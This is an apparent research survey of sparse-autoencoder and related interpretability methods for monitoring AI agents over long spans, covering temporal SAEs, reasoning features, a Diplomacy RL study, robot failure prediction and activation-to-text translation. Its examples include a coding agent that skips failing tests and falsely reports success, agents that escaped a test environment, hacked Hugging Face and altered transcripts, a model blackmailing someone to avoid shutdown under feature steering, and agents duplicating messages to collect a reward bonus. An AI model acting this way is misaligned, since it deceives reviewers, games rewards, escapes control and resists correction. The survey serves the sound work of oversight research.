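Suppose each activation has a lasting part with variance 1, which is the same throughout a 100-token passage, and a word-level part with variance 9, which varies independently at each token. Averaging over the passage reduces the variance of the word-level part to 9/100 = 0.09. The lasting parts of neighbouring passages have a correlation of 0.8, so one explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the other. Two idealised codes would get these scores for variance explained:

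| Target | Code with only the lasting part | Code with only the word-level part |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 10% | 90% |
| The passage's average | 92% | 8% |
| The neighbouring passage's average | 59% | 0% |

The word-level code is far better on single tokens and far worse on averages, so a high score may mean only that the target suits the code. *Beyond Token Scale* notes that Temporal SAEs, like BatchTopK SAEs, still reconstruct individual tokens. The two can share a ranking if the model, layer and sparsity are the same, but SAEs that reconstruct averages or predict neighbours belong in separate rankings.

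Smith and Lewicki compared their learned kernels with very different codes for sound, including Fourier analysis, which represents sound as a sum of steady waves. They measured how accurately each code reproduced the same recordings at a given number of bits per second. Between 10,000 and 20,000 bits per second, the kernels were about twice as accurate as the standard codes, but above 60,000 the standard codes were much more accurate.

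Researchers could do the same for text by measuring bits per token against the error in rebuilding every activation. This would give every method the same target, but it would reward word-level detail, which turn-averaged SAEs deliberately omit. A better test for a monitor would give every method the same episodes, labels, and number of features to read.

### Opposite results from the same method

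Even with the same target and the same measure, results can disagree. Both Bhalla and colleagues and Luo and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on the same layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with the same dictionary size and sparsity budget. They also used the same measure of smoothness, on which lower scores are smoother:

| Model | Group of features | Bhalla and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
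|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | High-level | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | Low-level | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | High-level | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Low-level | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The Gemma results agree exactly, but the Pythia results are reversed. The contrastive loss is supposed to make the high-level group steady, so the method seems to have failed at its main purpose in Luo and colleagues' Pythia version. Random variation is unlikely to explain the reversal, since they report an uncertainty of only 0.01.

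One known difference is in the reconstruction loss. Bhalla and colleagues' formula gives equal weight to reconstruction from the high-level features and from the whole dictionary, while Luo and colleagues used weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If the weight on the contrastive loss stayed the same, this change should have given it more influence over the high-level group, so it doesn't readily explain the reversal. The reversal may be partly due to the measure, which uses absolute changes in strength. A feature that rises from 0 to 6 scores twice as high as one that rises from 0 to 3 for the same change in activation, so a group with stronger features can seem less smooth even if it switches less often.

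The teams also disagree about what the high-level features represent. Both used t-SNE, which tries to place similar points close together, to plot Pythia codes for the last 20 tokens of exam questions. Bhalla and colleagues found strong clusters by subject, but Luo and colleagues found only limited separation. These plots are weaker evidence than the smoothness scores because they depend on the chosen questions and settings, and both teams judged the clusters by eye.

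An independent replication would help here, as it would with the conflicting results for Temporal Feature Analysis. An easier check is possible for Temporal SAEs because Bhalla and colleagues released their trained versions. Running both teams' evaluation code on the same released SAE would show whether the disagreement comes from training or measurement.

### Why slow features get lower explanation scores

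Explanation scores also depend on what the judge has to predict. In Luo and colleagues' persistent SAEs, the slowest features scored lower than the fast ones on both models (0.79 against 0.89 on Gemma, and 0.84 against 0.93 on Pythia). These scores use each feature's new firings and ignore the state that carries it forward, so the gap may not mean that slow features are harder to understand.

Suppose a feature tracks cosmology. In a 100-token passage on the subject, it fires anew on 10 tokens, and its state stays on for the rest. A second passage of 100 tokens is about cooking. A judge with the description "cosmology" predicts that the feature is on throughout the first passage and off throughout the second:

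| What the judge has to predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| New firings, token by token | 110 of 200 |
| The state, token by token | 200 of 200 |
| Whether the feature fires in each passage | 2 of 2 |

The same correct description scores between 55% and 100%. The penalty is likely to be worse for features that fire at punctuation, as slow features often do, because a description such as "cosmology" doesn't identify which commas activate the feature. Fast features don't have this problem, since a description such as "the phrase *all of*" identifies both the subject and the position.

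Temporal SAEs offer some support for this explanation. They have no separate state, so the score covers everything the decoder receives, and Luo and colleagues found almost no gap between their high-level and low-level features (0.85 against 0.86 on Gemma). But their high-level group contains a fifth of the dictionary, while the slow group in a persistent SAE contains only the slowest 1% of features, and these may actually be broader and harder to describe. Scoring the states of the slow features, or using whole passages, would show how much of the gap remains.

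Scores from different papers are not directly comparable either. Bhalla and colleagues gave a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia a score of 0.85 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, while Luo and colleagues gave one 0.91 with GPT-4o mini. Bhalla and colleagues warn that these scores are noisy and depend on the judge.

### The methods side by side

The costs below are relative to a token-level SAE, and the weight counts assume Gemma 2 2B and 16,384 features.

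| Method | One code covers | What links the tokens | What it tends to lose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled token-level features | Any span | A mean, maximum or other rule, applied after encoding | Order, and anything the SAE dropped at every token | Almost nothing extra |
| Temporal SAE | One token | A training loss that compares neighbouring codes | Lasting features that most texts share, such as "English" | Training on pairs of tokens |
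| Temporal Feature Analysis | One token | Attention to earlier tokens | Readable features for the lasting part | About 1 billion extra weights |
| Persistent SAE | One token, plus a fading state | A memory for each feature | Sudden endings | About 16,000 extra weights, and training on text in order |
| Turn-averaged SAE | One turn | Averaging before encoding | Most of the order, and short passages in long turns | No extra weights, but no code until the turn ends |
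| Cross-Chunk SAE | One passage | Predicting the neighbouring passage | Whatever neighbours don't share, and the direction of trends | No extra weights, but a separate run of the model for each passage |
| Step-level SAE | One reasoning step | Earlier text, given to the encoder and decoder | A direct link to the original model's activations | Training two language models |
| Temporal crosscoder | A short window | Separate weights for each position | Events outside the window, and patterns with varying gaps | About 75 million weights per position |

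## Whether the features capture strategy and intent

Someone who monitors an agent usually wants to know what it is trying to do, which is harder to identify than the topic of its text. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a rounding error in tax software. After several failed attempts, it marks the two failing tests as "skipped", runs the rest and reports that all tests pass.

| Property | In this episode |
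|---|---|
| Topic | Tax calculations |
| Style | Short, cheerful progress reports |
| Behaviour | Skipping two tests without mentioning it |
| Strategy | Getting a clean test report without fixing the error |
| Intent | Making the reviewer believe that the error is gone |

Different behaviours can serve the same strategy. The agent could also have got a clean report by loosening the tests or hard-coding the expected answers, and a feature for the strategy should fire on both of these as well as on skipping the tests. Agents can also behave the same way with different intentions. An agent might skip the two tests in good faith because it believed they covered a repealed tax rule, so a feature for the intention should distinguish the deceptive agent from the mistaken one.

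### Five tests for a feature

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that fires in this episode and labels it "hiding failures". The label would need to pass these tests:

| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| New wording | The feature still fires when the agent "quarantines" the tests and reports in a formal tone |
| Wording alone | It stays off when the user asks the agent to skip the tests and the agent says that it did |
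| Other tasks | It fires when an agent leaves failed samples out of a lab report |
| Added value | It finds cases that a probe, or a language model reading the transcript, would miss |
| Control | Weakening it in the agent's own activations makes the agent fix the error or admit the failure |

A feature can easily pass the control test without capturing intent. If the agent stops writing "skipped" but hides the failures in another way, the feature controls only the use of that word.

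None of the features for longer spans has passed all five tests. The passage-level backtracking feature did well on both wording tests, but Anthropic's turn-averaged features for incorrect answers have not been put through those tests. Luo and colleagues steered a model that was judging recorded prompt injections; they did not steer the agent itself.

### Reasoning features that follow phrases

George Ma, Zhongyuan Liang and colleagues applied the wording tests to token-level features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, first released in January 2026 and published at ICML. They compared 64-token pieces of written reasoning with 64-token pieces of ordinary text from the Pile. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose maximum strength differed most between the two kinds of text.

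They then inserted a few of the tokens or phrases most associated with each feature into the ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Those figures include small effects and use each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

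For 248 of the features that resisted this, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature responded to and tried to disprove its guess. It wrote texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that were meant not to. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it brought the feature above half its previous maximum, and a paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

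The zero is less decisive than it sounds, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could see how the feature responded each time. A good feature for legal text might also fail if a writer kept trying paraphrases until one didn't activate it. Running the procedure on widely accepted features would show how often it rejects good ones. The selection also favoured features that respond to cue words, because it used the maximum activation over 64 tokens, which a single strong activation can raise. A 64-token span also leaves little room for an argument to develop. The result is strong evidence against the usual way of finding reasoning features, but weaker evidence about dictionaries trained on longer spans.

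Ma and colleagues also steered with three of the features. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so those two features seem to have damaged the model's answers in general.

### Why sparsity may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such features. They write the activation during reasoning as

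$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is everything else about the reasoning. The cue looks the same each time. The rest varies with the problem and the phrasing, so they model $g$ as random noise spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1.

As before, a penalty $\lambda$ on strength takes $\lambda/2$ off every component and removes any that are smaller. Suppose the cue and the rest are equally strong ($a = b = 1$) and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The cue drops from 1 to 0.7. What happens to the rest depends on how many directions share it:

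| Directions | Typical size in each | Squared length that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.04% |

The paper proves that the surviving part shrinks exponentially with the number of directions, even if the dictionary contains every necessary direction, and it proves a similar result for TopK.

The conclusion depends on modeling $g$ as zero-mean noise, which leaves two examples of backtracking with nothing in common except the cue. If all backtracking shared another direction, the SAE would retain it just as it retains the cue. The theorem therefore shows what an SAE does when reasoning has no common direction, but it doesn't establish whether reasoning has one.

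Averaging over a passage weakens a cue that occurs on only one token, but it preserves a component present throughout. This may be why the passage-level dictionary found backtracking without the cue word. Averaging would not help with reasoning that is represented by a different direction each time it occurs.

### What agents learned from playing Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Promises are not binding, so strategy and deception are a large part of the game. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, to play Diplomacy by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it mostly for territory, with a small bonus for each message sent. They had 6,400 recorded episodes from two training runs, one in which the agent improved and one in which it stalled. For most of the analysis, they used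 900 episodes from the successful run.

The features came from a different model, Gemma 3 27B, which processed each transcript in overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens. A public token-level SAE with about 262,000 features encoded its activations. The researchers kept only the firings on the agent's text and pooled each feature over the episode in four ways (whether it fired at all, maximum, mean and sum). They then looked for features whose pooled values rose or fell as training progressed.

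Many features meant little alone, so a language model rated how interesting each one was, dropped the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest. For example, it combined four features about Napoleon, empires and royal titles into one "meta-feature" for imperial role play, which rose sharply around training step 13. For comparison, other language models summarised the full transcripts and proposed trends from the summaries.

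The SAE features showed that the agent increasingly:

- played an emperor and used royal titles
- proposed dividing the map into spheres of influence
- asked questions to gather intelligence
- corrected itself in the middle of a thought

The summaries showed broader trends, such as alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with tools. Yan and colleagues conclude that the features capture local behaviour, while the summaries capture strategy over a whole game.

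The short windows make this split almost unavoidable. An episode has about 50,000 tokens, and Gemma processed about 2% of it at a time. If the agent promised peace in one window and attacked 20,000 tokens later, none of Gemma's activations could connect the two events. Pooling could not connect them either, because it only adds up feature firings. A feature that detects a proposal to divide the map detects a strategic move, but it does not show whether the agent meant to keep to the proposal.

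### Did the Diplomacy findings hold up?

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 of the proposed trends without knowing which method had produced them. In a separate test, language models had to say which of two 250-token excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description of the trend:

| Source of the trend | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Significantly helped the models |
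|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Transcript summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |

The developers slightly preferred the summaries, while the language models got far more help from the grouped features. The difference is partly due to the length of the excerpts, since 250 tokens can easily contain a royal title but rarely a whole betrayal.

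The choice of excerpts also helped the features. If a trend was supposed to increase, the later excerpt came from a place where its feature fired. A judge who had read "imperial language increases" could pick the excerpt with "Your Majesty" and be right, even if such language had not become more common. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average gain from SAE features was 7 percentage points instead of 8. The selection doesn't explain the average gain, but that gain is much smaller than the 53 points for the best meta-feature.

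The trends closest to intent did poorly. One, that agents propose pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, did not significantly help the language models (p = 0.65). The researchers also gave the excerpt task to 32 volunteers. A trend about growing deception, taken from the summaries, lowered their accuracy by 23 points, while "Spheres of sovereignty", from the SAE features, raised it by 52 points. Seven of the 12 meta-features helped the volunteers, as did one of the six trends from the summaries. However, the 277 answers were spread over 18 trends and a control condition, so each trend had only about eight answers.

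Yan and colleagues then added ten of the behaviours, including coalition building and reciprocal exchange, to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 agent playing France. Its average score over ten games was 43.65, compared with 38.20 in ten games with the standard instructions, an improvement of 14%. The paper reports a p value of 0.006, but that matches the value for 20 games per group. With ten per group, the same averages and spreads give a p value between 0.05 and 0.07. It would also help to know how much the agent gains from ten pieces of ordinary Diplomacy advice.

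The features were more convincing as a way to debug training. From step 6, a classifier using 20 features could tell the successful run from the stalled one with an AUC above 0.8, three steps before their rewards separated. Most of the signal came from one feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. Other features revealed behaviour that nobody had labelled in advance. The agent had begun sending duplicate messages, which earned the bonus, and writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Simple text searches confirmed both habits, but only once someone knew what to search for.

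### Reading the transcript or reading the agent

All of these features describe how Gemma represents Qwen's text. If a sincere agent and a treacherous one wrote the same transcript, Gemma would produce the same codes for both. The agents' own activations could differ, because training had given them different weights. The Diplomacy transcripts, however, included the agent's written reasoning and diary, so Gemma's features could reflect a plan the agent had written down.

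Agents can also tamper with what they write. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved. METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out more skilful forgeries that it had missed. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

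An SAE trained on a separate model that reads the transcript would have had the same problem as the investigators, because it too would have relied on the transcript being honest. An SAE trained on the agent's own activations would not, but someone would have to record those activations, or keep the model and the original text to recompute them.

### Robots that are about to fail

Several robotics studies from 2026 examine the internals of the models that control the robots. These are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

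Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, at ten simulated household tasks. About half the attempts succeeded. The researchers averaged the activations over the image tokens at each step, encoded the averages with an SAE of 2,048 features and averaged each feature over the last 40 steps. A classifier on these features predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations.

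A warning helps only if the robot can still recover. The researchers therefore restarted the simulation from saved moments to estimate the point of no return, after which at most about one continuation in ten succeeded. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 for the features and 0.65 for the raw activations, with overlapping margins of error. The threshold for an alarm involves a steep trade-off:

| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Typical warning |
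|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

One feature fired most strongly when the arm had stalled near an object. Of the 30 attempts with its highest values, 29 failed. Another fired while the arm carried an object towards a basket, and 28 of its top 30 attempts succeeded. These features reflect how the attempt is going rather than the robot's plan.

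The classifier may also use the task as a clue. OpenVLA put two moka pots on a stove in 12% of attempts but put a book in a rack in 80%, so the classifier could predict failure just by recognising a moka pot. The study's baseline used only the elapsed time. Adding the task to that baseline would show how much the features reveal about the particular attempt. This objection applies less to the stalling feature, because the 30 attempts in which it was most active covered four tasks.

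Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) get closer to the robot's decisions in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They encoded each token separately and named features from a fixed list. Some names described the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others described the next action, such as "gripper closing next". A name counted only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the feature fired in new episodes.

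They also passed a version of the control test. In OpenVLA, holding a named feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction on at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movements, up from at most 25%. Other features and random directions had little effect. In a second model, π0.5, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Raising a feature that reliably accompanies a decision can therefore work against that decision, so anyone planning to steer an agent should first check which way the feature pushes.

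To detect failures, Ahmed and colleagues tracked how often each feature was active over three time windows and how often it switched on or off. On π0.5 in simulation, this worked about as well as using the full activations (an AUC of 0.991 against 0.988), with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts instead of 6%. Without this history, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.13 on two of OpenVLA's three groups of tasks. On a physical robot with few recorded failures, the main version of the method was not clearly better than chance.

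The features can also be used to tell a misperception from a bad decision, much like telling a mistaken agent from a deceptive one. If a gripper closes too early, camera footage cannot show whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close before reaching it. If "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, the model decided too early. This method works in the paper's example, but the written diagnoses were right about the kind of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

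A feature can predict failure without recognising a strategy, since a robot can follow a sensible plan and still drop the pot. Conversely, the coding agent that skips its tests is deceptive, but its episode looks like a success to any automatic check, so a detector trained on outcomes would learn to treat its deception as a sign of success. The decision features are better evidence that features capture strategy, but they concern the next movement rather than a plan that spans the task.

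*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets. It trains an SAE on the agent's state at each decision, with an added loss that trains the sparse code to predict the agent's action. It then compares the features with action patterns that depend on the rule in force. These patterns are simple strategies, and researchers can check them because they know the rule.

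### The case for optimism

Some features in language models change behaviour in ways that look like motive. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner at Anthropic tested several candidate features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their scenario, an assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the person, while strengthening the others had no effect.

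Two of these features fired on similar texts and promoted similar words, but they connected to different later features. The one that led to blackmail fed into features about acting on desperation, while the other fed into features about describing it. The usual method, reading the texts on which a feature fires, would not have revealed this difference.

Connections are only a modest guide in general. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rank lookalike features by how likely each was to change an answer. It scored 0.457 from example texts alone and 0.355 with all the information, including the connections, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. The blackmail result shows that turning up the feature can produce the behaviour, but to use it as a monitor, one would need to know how often it is on before an agent misbehaves unprompted.

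In a 2025 auditing exercise, features also helped teams find a secret goal that developers had trained a model to pursue. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, SAE analysis was one of the two most effective of eight techniques in a follow-up comparison. The goal may have been unusually easy to find because the developers had taught it through documents describing it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) describes comparing a model's features before and after a harmful round of training to find those behind its misbehaviour. The method suits problems that training introduces, because the earlier version of the model provides a baseline.

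### Properties that may have no direction

An SAE can give a property its own feature only if the property corresponds to a direction, and some intentions may be relations between other things. Suppose the coding agent's activations have one direction for what it believes about the tests and another for what it reports. Each is +1 for "pass" and −1 for "fail". A possible feature subtracts the belief from the report:

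| Belief | Report | Report minus belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0 |
| Fail | Fail | 0 |
| Fail | Pass | 2 |
| Pass | Fail | −2 |

With a threshold of 1, this feature detects false claims of success, but false claims of failure are at the other end of the scale. No single direction in this space can put both kinds of lie above the threshold and both honest reports below it. A general feature for lying is possible only if the model itself computes whether its report and belief disagree and represents the result.

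Training might not find the feature for false success, because the belief and report directions already reconstruct all four cases. A combined feature is useful mainly when the combination is common enough that using one active feature instead of two improves sparsity, and an agent that rarely lies provides few examples.

An agent might also have learned a strategy that it uses only under certain conditions, such as skipping tests when no reviewer will look. The rule is stored in its weights, and its activations may show nothing unusual until the condition arises. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many features or stored nonlinearly, in which case their tests of single features would miss it. A probe over many features could find such information, given labelled examples.

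I think the strong version of this argument is unproven. The desperation feature shows that some influences on behavior have a usable direction. But a disposition that makes blackmail more likely is simpler than a plan with several steps, and nobody has shown that such a plan has its own direction.

### Translating activations into words

A written description can express a relation or a plan even when the dictionary has no entry for it. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use such descriptions to rebuild activations. They start from copies of the model under study and recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

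In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with something other than "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house". This tests whether changing a plan changes what the model writes, although the plan covers only one line of verse.

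The descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. These suspicions appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The descriptions can't be checked directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains. The training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, which is only indirect evidence that a description is true.

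*LatentQA* takes a related approach and trains a model to answer questions about activations. One could ask it whether an agent means to deceive its reviewer. But activations contain much of the surrounding text, so the answer might reflect what any reader would infer from that text. The autoencoders have the same weakness, particularly because their training begins with summaries of the text up to each token. Comparing the answers with those of a language model given only the transcript would show how much the activations add.

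Anthropic has nevertheless moved in this direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on translating activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced a similar move at Google DeepMind away from complete reverse-engineering.

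Lindsey argues that capturing strategy and intent matters more as models improve. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a transcript may reveal less of what it is doing.

An SAE feature is the same measurement every time, so a researcher can count how often it fires across thousands of episodes, as the Diplomacy study did. This is harder with descriptions, because two descriptions of the same activation may use different words, and each one requires running another language model. A description might be better for discovering that the coding agent is hiding failures, while a fixed feature or probe might take less compute to check for this in every later episode.
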